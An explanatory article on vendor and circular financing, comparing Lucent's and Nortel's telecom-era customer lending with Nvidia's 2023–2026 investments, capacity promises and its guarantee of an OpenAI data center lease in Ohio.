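# Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan and the question of circular demand

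## Sellers that finance their buyers, and the telecoms collapse of 2000–2002

In vendor financing, a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts so that they can buy its products. Makers of cars, tractors and excavators have done this for decades with little controversy. Critics object when the buyer has few other ways to pay, because the seller's own money or credit then returns to it as sales revenue. This is called circular financing, and in the AI industry the argument about it has centered on Nvidia. On August 10, 2026, Nvidia and six finance firms announced plans to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors so that Nvidia's customers could borrow to buy its chips. The chips would serve as collateral, which a lender may seize and sell if the borrower does not pay. The $500 billion is a target in preliminary agreements, not money already raised.

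Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips originally made to draw video-game images. Because a GPU performs thousands of calculations at once, it also suits training and running AI models, and Nvidia became the largest supplier of chips for that work. Its biggest customers are technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which have large profits from other businesses to spend. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the models, have no older business to fund them, and they rent much of the computing they need. Some of it comes from neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips and usually buy them with borrowed money. CoreWeave is the best known. A neocloud repays its lenders from rent, which may come from an AI laboratory that pays it partly from sales and partly with its investors' money. A single chip sale can therefore depend on several companies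 staying solvent.

### Why a seller puts up money, and in what form

Customers often ask for financing, and a rival would provide it if the seller refused. Lucent Technologies, a telephone-equipment maker, explained in its 2001 annual report to US regulators (*Form 10-K405*) that some customers would not consider a supplier for a network project unless it arranged or provided long-term financing, sometimes for more than $1 billion. RCR Wireless' *Vendors under constraints to fund carriers* reported that such requests were already common in 1998 and that suppliers were using credit to win accounts. Leslie Rogers, who ran Lucent's customer finance in North America, told a conference that year that "loans are not investments without repayment expectations", which she said came as a shock to her own sales team.

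A seller can help finance a customer's purchases in three ways, which differ in where the cash comes from and who loses money if the customer fails.

| Form | Who supplies the cash | Who loses if the customer fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | The seller, or nobody at first: it may ship the goods and wait for payment | The seller, for whatever the collateral does not cover |
| Investment in the customer's shares | The seller | The seller and the other shareholders, who rank behind every lender |
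| Guarantee of the customer's debt | An outside lender | The seller up to the amount it promised, and the lender beyond that |

A guarantee is a promise to pay some or all of what another company owes if that company fails to pay. The press often calls it a "backstop". The seller pays nothing when it signs the guarantee. The customer can borrow more, or more cheaply, because the lender can rely on the seller's credit as well as the customer's.

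### A $10 billion investment, worked through

Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on the supplier's products. If the supplier's gross margin is 75%, it books $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Its cash falls by $2.5 billion, because the $10 billion it invested comes back as sales but it also pays $2.5 billion for production. In return, it holds a $10 billion stake in the customer.

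If the stake then becomes worthless, the supplier writes off $10 billion. After the $7.5 billion profit on the sale, its net loss is $2.5 billion, which is what it spent on production, so in effect it gave the products away. But the revenue stays in the accounts for the year of the sale, while the write-off appears later on a different line, as an investment loss. Until then, anyone who judges the company by its sales growth is counting demand that the company funded itself.

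The $2.5 billion figure understates the supplier's loss if it could have sold the same goods to another buyer for cash. It would then have made $7.5 billion instead of losing $2.5 billion, so the failed deal cost it $10 billion.

The other two forms have much the same result. A supplier that lends the $10 billion and recovers nothing also loses $2.5 billion. If an outside bank lends the money and the supplier guarantees all of it, the supplier has $7.5 billion of real cash profit until the customer defaults. It then pays the bank $10 billion and is also left with a $2.5 billion loss, though the timing of the loss differs.

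This arithmetic also explains why a manufacturer will lend where a bank will not. Leaving interest aside, a bank that lends $10 billion needs $10 billion back, while the supplier in the example breaks even if it recovers $2.5 billion. *Emergence of Captive Finance Companies and Risk Segmentation in Loan Markets* (Barron, Chong and Staten, 2008) models this difference. A seller with some power over its prices profits from the product as well as the loan, so the model predicts that its finance arm (a "captive" finance company) will set looser credit standards than an independent lender and that its borrowers will repay less often. Records from a large US credit bureau supported the prediction. The loans studied were consumer loans, far smaller than those for billion-dollar data centers, but the reasoning does not depend on size. It suggests that the higher a seller's margin, the weaker the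 borrowers it can afford to finance.

### Three complaints under one word

People who call a deal circular may mean that the supplier's own money pays for the sale, as it does in the example. If a pension fund or an insurer lends the money instead, the supplier is paid with someone else's cash, and in that narrow sense the deal is not circular.

They may instead be asking who bears the loss. The answer can be different for the same transaction. If the seller fully guarantees an outside lender's loan, the lender supplies all the money but takes little of the risk, as long as the seller stays solvent. The sale then relies on the seller's credit, so a definition of circular financing has to mention credit as well as money.

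Or they may doubt that end users, both subscribers and businesses, will pay enough to cover the cost of what the customer has bought. A network is a good investment only if enough people subscribe, whether outsiders or the supplier financed it. Seller financing can delay finding out whether enough will, because the customer can keep buying on the supplier's credit after a skeptical bank would have stopped lending. The telecoms boom went wrong on all three counts, though not to the same degree.

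### Lucent and Nortel

In the late 1990s, many new telephone and data carriers set out to build networks while they still had few subscribers. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, and the Canadian company Nortel sold them much of the equipment. Lucent was then the world's largest telecommunications-equipment company, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees in fiscal 1999, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Some of the boom's "biggest and most reckless lenders" were industrial companies rather than banks, Peterson wrote in the Euromoney article *Vendor finance*.

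Lucent's commitments to finance customers reached $8.1 billion in September 2000, about a fifth of its 1999 revenue. The figures below come from its annual reports.

| Lucent's customer financing, $ billion | Sept. 30, 2000 | Sept. 30, 2001 | Sept. 30, 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 6.7 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Guarantees | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total committed | 8.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Part that customers had drawn | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

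Lucent's total customer credit fell by $2.8 billion in the first year, while the amount drawn rose by $1 billion. Customers borrowed more as their other sources of capital shrank, which is when a lender least wants them to. By September 2001, Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion drawn. A year later, it had reserves of about $950 million against $1.1 billion, so it expected to recover very little of what remained.

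Lucent planned to sell these loans to banks and other investors and use the freed capacity to lend again, but Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records that for large amounts it could find no buyer on reasonable terms, or none at all. In September 2000, Lucent and an outside party set up a trust to buy customer loans with outside money. The trust stopped buying when rating agencies downgraded Lucent in February 2001. By September 2002 it held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all of them in default. Lucent had moved the loans off its balance sheet, but the report's footnotes show that its own insurance subsidiary had taken on the credit risk. The subsidiary had reinsured losses above the first $90 million with an unrelated insurer, which now owed it $298 million, most of the total loss.

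Nortel Networks followed the same course. Its *Form 10-K* for 2001 puts its customer financing at $5.2 billion at the end of 2000 and $2.1 billion a year later. During the boom, Nortel had regularly transferred such loans to third-party lenders, but in 2001 those lenders largely withdrew, partly because credit ratings, including Nortel's, were falling. Nortel increased its provisions for customer receivables and financings by about $1.07 billion that year. Much of the drop in its commitments, however, came from customers that missed the conditions for borrowing or cut their orders, which allowed Nortel to reduce or withdraw their credit. Both companies were lucky that customers had drawn less than half of the credit they had been promised, because an undrawn commitment is much less risky for the lender than a loan.

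Collateral gave lenders limited protection. Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that the best bid for NETtel's assets that December was $21.4 million. That was about 14 cents for each dollar of the credit line, while Nortel, with a gross margin of 45.9% in 2000, needed about 54 cents on the dollar to recover its production costs on a typical sale. Half-built networks are poor collateral in a slump because the only companies that could use them are trying to sell their own.

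Lucent's charges for customer financing were about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2001 and $765 million in fiscal 2002. Its losses from continuing operations over those two years were about ten times as much, at $26 billion, and included huge restructuring and tax charges. Lost sales hurt Lucent more than the lending did, as revenue fell by 26% and then by a further 42%. A manufacturer that finances its buyers risks losing the loan and future orders at the same time, and the lost orders can be much the larger loss. *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) places the company on the brink of bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003. By fiscal 2006, after also selling or spinning off several businesses, Lucent had revenue of $8.8 billion and 29,800 employees. The French company Alcatel absorbed it that December.

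Carriers borrowed heavily from bond investors and banks, and equipment makers did not pay for most of the boom. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) traces the bankruptcies of several large carriers to earnings growth that never came. The outside lenders had no equipment to sell, but they still misjudged end users' demand. A third party's willingness to finance a sale therefore does not prove that the sale is sound.

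### Winstar

The best-documented case is Lucent's lending to Winstar Communications, a New York company that was building a worldwide broadband network. Circuit Judge Sloviter (2009) summarized the record from the bankruptcy litigation in the federal appeals court opinion *In re Winstar Communications*.

In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line secured by virtually all of Winstar's assets. Under a supply agreement from the same month, Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% thereafter, or pay surcharges. Winstar had already raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion in the bond market when it raised another $1.15 billion from a group of banks in May 2000, and it repaid Lucent the roughly $1.2 billion it owed. If Lucent had stopped there, Winstar would be an example of successful vendor financing, in which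 the seller financed a young customer until ordinary lenders took over. But Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so it opened a second $2 billion credit line with weaker collateral. Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time under the new line.

After a 21-day trial, the bankruptcy judge found that Lucent had used Winstar as "a mere instrumentality to inflate Lucent's own revenues". Winstar's purchases in the last month of a quarter, when Lucent was about to report its sales, averaged eight times those in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000, with Lucent short of its target, Winstar agreed to pay $135 million for software, though it could use less than $20 million worth. Lucent agreed to pay Winstar credits before the bill fell due so that Winstar could afford the software, and booked almost all of the price as revenue.

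Two months later Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million. Lucent's contract entitled it to the proceeds, and it threatened to cut off further credit unless it got them. On December 7, 2000, Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy the following April, and Lucent lodged claims of nearly $1 billion. The courts ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million. A bankruptcy trustee can normally reclaim such payments only if the debtor made them in the ninety days before filing, but the period is a year if the recipient was an "insider". The appeals court agreed that Lucent had been close enough to Winstar, and had dealt with it unfairly enough, to count as one. Lucent argued that it had merely driven a hard bargain, but the judges distinguished a lender that presses for repayment from one that can make its borrower buy things it does not need.

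About $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion that Lucent set aside for bad debts in fiscal 2001 was for three projects, including Winstar and One.Tel, an Australian carrier that failed a month after Winstar. The US securities regulator, the SEC, also charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud over side agreements and credits that its staff had allegedly used to induce purchases. Vendor financing does not require fraud, but it makes it harder for customers to refuse sales staff who have a quarterly target to meet.

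### Computer leasing, which lasted

IBM financed its customers from the start and continued to do so. Before 1956 it only leased its machines, and customers could return them at 30 days' notice (IT Jungle, 2004). That year IBM settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to sell its equipment as well, at prices in line with its rents, and independent leasing companies emerged that bought IBM machines and rented them out. In 2008 perhaps 80% of mainframe customers still leased, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Leasing IT's Mainframe Future* (2008).

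The difference from telecoms was partly in the customers. Mainframe users were mostly banks, insurers, government agencies and large manufacturers, which paid the rent from income unrelated to IBM. Winstar could pay only if the network it was buying on credit attracted subscribers.

*Captive Finance and the Coase Conjecture* (Murfin and Pratt, 2014) argues that lending to buyers helps manufacturers such as Caterpillar, Deere and Toyota, which lend on the scale of large banks, protect the resale value of their machines. A manufacturer that has sold a machine for cash no longer has a stake in its value, so it has an incentive to flood the market with more. Buyers foresee this and pay less. In the paper's two-period model, the yearly rental value of a machine is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the number of machines in use and *a* and *b* are constants. When banks finance the purchases, a machine sells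 for 0.9*a* and is worth 0.3*a* a period later, a fall of two-thirds. When the manufacturer lends the money itself, overproduction would push the machine's value below the loan balance, borrowers would hand the machines back, and the manufacturer would take the loss. It therefore makes fewer machines, each of which sells for *a* and keeps half its value a period later, and its total profit is a ninth higher than when banks lend.

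Prices at used-equipment auctions fit the theory. In the published version of the study, *Who Finances Durable Goods and Why It Matters*, machines financed entirely by their maker lost 14 to 20 percentage points less of their value than machines the maker did not finance. Some of the difference reflects sturdier products, and the effect appears only where the maker has power over prices, as IBM did.

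The independent lessors and those who insured or lent to them had no such control, and this hurt them more than once. In the 1970s leasing companies bought insurance at Lloyd's of London against customers canceling their leases early. IBM then brought out a better machine, and customers canceled. Time's *Wrecks, fires and lawsuits* put the losses at about $340 million by early 1980; Lloyd's' *More historic claims* gives a total of $400 million. The computer-leasing business of Itel, a large lessor, had collapsed in 1979. In the late 1980s IBM's profits were down, and it began replacing older equipment as fast as it could. Tech Monitor described lessors whose plans had assumed high residual values, the prices machines could fetch at the end of their leases. Banks had financed hundreds of millions of dollars of leases on one family of 2.5-gigabyte IBM disk drives. Wiener's *Leasing the balloon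 that's about to burst* warned that many of these deals were already under water as used prices fell, and that IBM was about to release a drive that held three times as much.

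## 2023 to early 2026: Nvidia buys shares in its customers and promises to rent their spare capacity

Many of Nvidia's newer customers are more like Winstar than like the banks and insurers IBM served, because they can pay only if they find users for the capacity they are buying on credit. From 2023, Nvidia supported these customers mainly by buying their shares and promising to rent computing capacity they could not sell. Most of their loans came from outside lenders.

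### Loans secured on chips

A neocloud has little to offer a lender except its contracts with tenants and its chips, which it pledges as collateral. The lender runs the risk that tenants will fail to pay and that the chips will lose value, and a glut of computing capacity would cause both at once. In the fall of 2026, lenders openly disagreed about what a used chip is worth.

CoreWeave was borrowing against its GPUs by 2023. *Nvidia's AI Boom Is Being Financed By Wall Street's Newest Asset Class* (Jain, 2026) lists a $2.3 billion loan facility secured on GPUs that year, a $7.5 billion facility in 2024 and a $2.6 billion term loan in 2025. CoreWeave also sold $2 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. More than $10 billion of its funding was private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than banks or the public bond market.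 Analysts put its chip-backed debt at about $10.45 billion.

Other neoclouds followed. Lambda raised $500 million against its GPUs and later signed a $1.5 billion chip-leasing deal with Nvidia. Crusoe, in which Nvidia also invested, borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars, and Fluidstack reportedly raised more than $10 billion. Analysts put the sector's total at "more than $20 billion", which is probably low, since CoreWeave and Fluidstack alone would account for all of it.

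### The promise to CoreWeave

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia, already a shareholder, had agreed to buy cloud services initially valued at $6.3 billion. The contract grew out of an April 2023 arrangement and requires Nvidia to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Nvidia said it wanted to ensure that computing capacity would be in place when needed, because data centers take a long time to build.

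CoreWeave first offers its capacity to ordinary customers. Nvidia has to rent whatever they don't take, whether or not it has a use for it, so CoreWeave in effect holds an option to sell computing time to Nvidia.

To see why a lender cares, suppose a data center earns $400 million a year in rent when full, costs $80 million a year to run, and owes its lenders $250 million a year in interest and principal.

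| | Rent from customers | Rent from Nvidia | Left after running costs | Owed to lenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | $400m | – | $320m | $250m |
| Half empty, no promise | $200m | – | $120m | $250m |
| Half empty, Nvidia pays 80% of the usual price | $200m | $160m | $280m | $250m |

Without the promise, a half-empty building defaults. With it, the building pays its lenders in full and has $30 million to spare.

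Lenders charge more interest when default is more likely. Suppose a lender expects a 10% chance of default each year and would recover 60 cents on the dollar. Its expected loss is 40% of 10%, or 4% of the loan a year, so it has to charge roughly that much above the rate on a safe loan. If Nvidia's promise cuts the chance of default to 2%, the expected loss falls to 0.8%. On a $1 billion loan, the neocloud saves about $32 million a year in interest, and Nvidia has not yet spent anything. Some lenders would also lend more against the same chips, or lend before the neocloud had signed any tenants. Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion* similarly says that the promise helps CoreWeave finance its infrastructure earlier.

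The saving depends on Nvidia's ability to pay in a bad year. CoreWeave would have a lot of unsold capacity mainly if demand for AI computing fell, which would also reduce Nvidia's chip sales. This is called wrong-way risk, where the event that triggers a promise also weakens the company that made it. The risk hardly matters for a $6.3 billion contract, because Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion in a single quarter that fall, but it matters more as the promises add up.

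According to Sacra, Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in early 2026. At that point Nvidia supplied CoreWeave's chips, owned shares in the company and had promised to rent its spare capacity.

Nvidia made two further kinds of promise to neoclouds. The older kind guarantees their rent on buildings. In fiscal 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026, Nvidia guaranteed $3.5 billion of leases for "land, power, and shell", meaning a site with electricity and an empty building. In exchange, it received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price (NVIDIA, 2026). The tenants put $712 million in escrow to cover defaults, and the guarantees shrink over five to seven years as the tenants pay rent. If a tenant defaults and the escrow runs out, Nvidia can take over the lease and use the building itself or sublet it.

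The newer kind of agreement extends the CoreWeave idea to other companies. Between May and July 2026, Nvidia introduced agreements under which what it calls AI clouds buy its systems and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from them, typically for six years. An AI cloud can withdraw the capacity whenever another customer offers a better rate, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. If business goes well enough, Nvidia also receives a share of the AI cloud's revenue from those customers. NVIDIA (2026) put these commitments at $36 billion on July 26, 2026, nearly six times the CoreWeave contract, with the first payments due in fiscal 2028. Nvidia wrote that it made them because AI clouds and AI model makers have strong demand but "currently lack the ability" to secure long-term contracts and investment-grade financing, which is for borrowers that rating agencies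 consider unlikely to default. The commitments gave these customers the backing of Nvidia's credit standing instead of cash.

### The OpenAI letter of intent and what replaced it

On September 22, 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers running Nvidia systems (OpenAI, 2025). (Data-center projects are often measured by the electric power they draw.) Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. The $100 billion was the largest figure in the early argument about circular demand, but the two companies never completed the agreement in its original form.

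That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* that analysts estimated the whole project could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion of revenue, or $50 billion per gigawatt. On those figures, Nvidia would have funded a fifth of OpenAI's purchases from it and received OpenAI shares in return. The letter was therefore circular in the narrowest sense, but only for that fifth of the sales. OpenAI would have had to find the other four-fifths elsewhere, and the bigger uncertainty was who would provide it.

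Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news. In its quarterly report of November 19, 2025, the company warned that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI, as Newsio (2025) noted the next day. On December 2, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told a conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." She added that the roughly $500 billion of sales Nvidia then expected from its two newest chip generations over 2025 and 2026 included nothing from the letter. That figure matches the analysts' estimate for OpenAI only by coincidence.

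By the beginning of February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). He was legally correct, since a letter of intent to invest "up to" a sum does not oblige anyone to pay it. But many investors had treated the sum as real for four months.

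On February 27 OpenAI announced a different deal in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Nvidia would contribute $30 billion to a $110 billion funding round, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

| | Letter of intent, September 2025 | Agreement, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's investment | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion |
| How it was set | In steps, as each gigawatt came into use | As part of a funding round with other investors |
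| Capacity on Nvidia systems | At least 10 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts: 3 for running models, 2 for training them |

The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.6% of the company. If a gigawatt is still worth $50 billion to Nvidia, its investment would equal about 12% of what it stands to earn from the 5 gigawatts, down from 20% under the letter.

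At a Morgan Stanley conference on March 4, Huang said a $100 billion investment in OpenAI was "probably not in the cards". Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's plan to go public. He said the $30 billion agreement was final, in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. Nvidia did not pay it all at once. The company put $18.6 billion into all private companies and infrastructure funds combined between late January and April 26, when it still had $27 billion of investment commitments to meet.

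OpenAI bought few chips itself but was already a large source of Nvidia's revenue, because it rented them from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia estimated in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026), part of its annual report, that one company had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its fiscal 2026 revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. It did not name the company but described it as an "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself.

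### Anthropic, xAI and the later stakes

In a deal of November 18, 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as Fortune (2025) reported. Azure buys chips from Nvidia, so Anthropic's spending can reach Nvidia indirectly. On an earnings call the next day, Kress said that Anthropic was adopting Nvidia's systems for the first time, with an initial commitment of up to 1 gigawatt.

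Nvidia's $10 billion was at most a third of the $30 billion Anthropic had promised to spend on Azure. Nvidia would receive only part of that $30 billion, because Azure's prices also have to cover buildings, electricity and Microsoft's profit. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $7 billion that October, a figure Kress quoted as evidence of demand, so it had committed more than four years of sales at that rate. It could pay only by growing very quickly or raising more money from investors. In March 2026 Huang said the $10 billion would probably be Nvidia's last investment in Anthropic, according to Newsquawk (2026).

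The size of Nvidia's stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less clear. Fortune, citing the data firm PitchBook, reported that Nvidia invested $6 billion in xAI in November 2025 and $6.6 billion in OpenAI in October. Both figures appear to be the totals of funding rounds in which Nvidia was one of several investors. Nvidia reported about $3.7 billion in strategic investments for the whole quarter ending October 26, which is inconsistent with $6.6 billion for OpenAI alone. On the November call, recorded in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress named Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Reflection and Thinking Machines among the company's investments. She mentioned xAI as a builder of very large data centers but did not name it as an investment.

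Nvidia continued to buy stakes in 2026. In July it made a "substantial" investment in Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, according to *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026), which doesn't give the amount. Some of Nvidia's other purchases had little to do with financing customers. For example, it put $5 billion into Intel as part of a plan to design chips together.

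By July 26, 2026, Nvidia valued its shareholdings in other companies at $99 billion and had committed to invest another $25 billion. Paper gains on these holdings came to about $16 billion in the quarter to April, when Nvidia's total pre-tax income was $69.9 billion. In the six months to July, it wrote down its private holdings by only $150 million. But these gains are weak evidence that the investments were sound, because the value of an AI company's shares depends on the same expectations as Nvidia's chip sales. If those expectations fell, Nvidia would lose revenue and investment income together.

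### The argument of November 2025

The OpenAI letter and the Anthropic deal, two months apart, made circular financing a public controversy. Fortune (2025) described "one giant blob of AI companies" passing the same billions around. The two best-known critics were short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls.

Jim Chanos argued that companies were building AI infrastructure with too much borrowed money, secured on hardware that quickly loses its value. In Jain's summary of his argument, the sales and customers were real, but the customers relied increasingly on debt, so Nvidia's revenue would depend on lenders' willingness to keep lending.

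Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, thought that Nvidia paid its staff too much in shares and spent too much on share buybacks. He also thought that its customers were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which made their profits look higher than they were, and he included Nvidia in a wider criticism of circular financing. He preferred to compare Nvidia to Cisco, a network-equipment maker whose sales had soared and then slumped around 2000.

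A third, much weaker attack came from Shanaka Anslem Perera, a little-known author on the newsletter site Substack, who claimed to have uncovered a $610 billion circular-financing fraud. Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, which does not defend the company, found plain errors in Perera's article. For instance, the article quoted the chip distributor Arrow Electronics on Nvidia, but Arrow had not mentioned Nvidia in its results.

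Over the weekend of November 22, Nvidia answered both Burry and Perera in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. The company denied relying on vendor financing or using special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own assets and borrow against them. It acknowledged one guarantee, recorded in its accounts at a negligible value. It said customers took an average of 53 days to pay, about the same as before. It also said its strategic investments had come to about $4.7 billion in the first nine months of the fiscal year, a small share of its revenue, and that the startups it backed raised most of their money from others, as The American Bazaar also reported.

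Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reported that both critics disputed Nvidia's denial. Burry said he stood by his analysis and was not accusing Nvidia of being another Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud in 2001. Deep News' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options* (2025) reported that in a longer reply he called the memo "one straw man after another" and disclosed that he held put options. These options gain value when a share falls, so Burry, like Nvidia, had a financial interest in being believed.

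The disagreement was partly about what counts as vendor financing. Nvidia's denial was broadly fair if the term means only lending customers the purchase price, but not if it includes buying their shares, which Nvidia was plainly doing. Three months later, the company wrote in its annual report that its investments included "AI model makers that purchase our products directly or through CSPs" (cloud service providers).

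The memo's claim about guarantees was also narrower than it sounded. By then Nvidia had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity. That promise protects CoreWeave's lenders much as a guarantee would, but it is a contract to buy services.

Payment terms have since loosened. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia disclosed that it sometimes gives investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. These terms amount to short loans from Nvidia to financially strong customers. Unpaid bills rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July. The July total equals about 60 days of sales at the latest quarter's rate, up from 51 in January. The increase is modest and isn't evidence that weak customers are failing to pay.

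### How much revenue the investments could have funded

Critics accuse Nvidia of buying its own revenue. The largest share it could have bought is its investments divided by its revenue, which assumes that every dollar it invested came back as a chip order.

| Period | Invested in private companies and funds, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine months to October 26, 2025 | 4.7 | 147.8 | 3% |
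| Quarter to January 25, 2026 | 12.8 | 68.1 | 19% |
| Quarter to April 26, 2026 | 18.6 | 81.6 | 23% |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | 13.1 | 96.2 | 14% |

The January figure is the annual total of $17.5 billion minus the $4.7 billion in the memo, and the July figure leaves out infrastructure funds. Neither figure includes purchases of shares in listed companies. With those included, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, or 24% of its revenue.

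Nvidia's main argument was correct when it sent the memo. Its investments were worth $4.7 billion, or 3% of its sales, and nine-month revenue had grown by far more than that, so the investments could not account for much of the growth. Within one quarter, investments had risen to about a fifth of sales. Critics who warned in November 2025 about where the deals were heading had a better case than those who said Nvidia had already manufactured its results.

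Even the later percentages overstate how much money came back to Nvidia. AI laboratories also spend money on salaries, electricity and other companies' chips, and cloud providers keep part of the rent that laboratories pay them. Some of the money went to companies such as Intel that are not mainly Nvidia's customers. About half of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from the largest cloud and consumer internet companies, most of which can pay from their own profits.

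In another respect, the calculation understates Nvidia's influence, because a company with more money from shareholders can borrow more. Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion in a neocloud that borrows $3 for every $1 its shareholders put in. The neocloud can now spend $8 billion. If it spends half of that on Nvidia's chips, the $2 billion investment leads to $4 billion of sales. At most $2 billion of that could be Nvidia's own money. The rest comes from lenders, who might not have lent it without Nvidia's investment.

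The table omits the guarantees and capacity promises because Nvidia makes them without paying anything up front. The $36 billion of agreements with AI clouds equals a fifth of Nvidia's revenue for the six months to July. Adding the $42.4 billion of share purchases would bring the total to 44%, but the two amounts are not directly comparable because the promises run for about six years and some of the chip sales they support probably fall in later periods. Still, by the summer of 2026, a calculation based only on Nvidia's cash investments left out much of its support for customers, even before it guaranteed an OpenAI data center in Ohio that August.

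If the investments failed, Nvidia could absorb the loss. Its net income for those six months was $118 billion, nearly three times what it spent on shares. Because its gross margin is about 75%, it would lose about a quarter of any invested money that had come back as orders. Lucent was in a far weaker position when its customers began to default.

Chanos's argument needs a different test, because the debt he worried about is on the customers' books. Neoclouds had taken out about $20 billion in chip-backed loans over about three years, equal to 9% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026 alone. Even if the true total was twice as large, such loans had paid for only a small part of Nvidia's sales by early 2026. The dependence he warned about was still at an early stage. The plan Nvidia announced that August, with a target of more than $500 billion, would make it much greater if lenders provided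 the money.

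## July and August 2026: Nvidia agrees to guarantee an OpenAI data center in Ohio

Before August 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed about $3.5 billion of other companies' rent. On August 17, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent at one site in southern Ohio. That maximum is three and a half times the $30 billion Nvidia had agreed to invest in OpenAI that February.

### The July talks

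The site, the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, includes a closed uranium-enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, plans to build and own data centers there and rent them to OpenAI. In July, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for OpenAI's lease and financing for $350 billion of chip purchases.

*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) treated the $250 billion as a debt guarantee. *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) called it a lease guarantee within a $500 billion project. The difference is small in practice, because SB Energy would repay its lenders from OpenAI's rent, so guaranteeing the lease also protects the lenders.

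Lenders can assess a data center's land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years with some confidence, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*. They are less comfortable with the tenant, a young company promising to pay rent for two decades.

When the talks became public, Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day, which Fortune (2026) attributed to concern about circular financing. Nvidia had about 24.1 billion shares and had been buying them back at around $202 each in the preceding weeks, so the fall briefly cut its market value by about $220 billion, nearly as much as the guarantee under discussion. Even pessimistic investors would not have expected Nvidia to lose the full amount of the guarantee. If the talks caused the drop, investors were probably more worried about Nvidia's sales than about the payout, because a customer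 that cannot rent a building on its own credit may also be unable to keep buying chips.

### The terms

Nvidia announced the agreement on August 17 and gave the details in its quarterly report nine days later.

| Term | What Nvidia agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum payout | $105 billion across all the leases |
| Capacity | 4.25 of a planned 8 gigawatts, with an option to support the rest |
| What it covers | Part of the cost of the data centers, their power supply and transmission lines, but no chips |
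| Start | When each lease begins, as nine data centers enter service from 2028 |
| Length | Up to 20 years for each lease |
| Trigger | OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent |
| In return | The site uses only Nvidia computing systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions |

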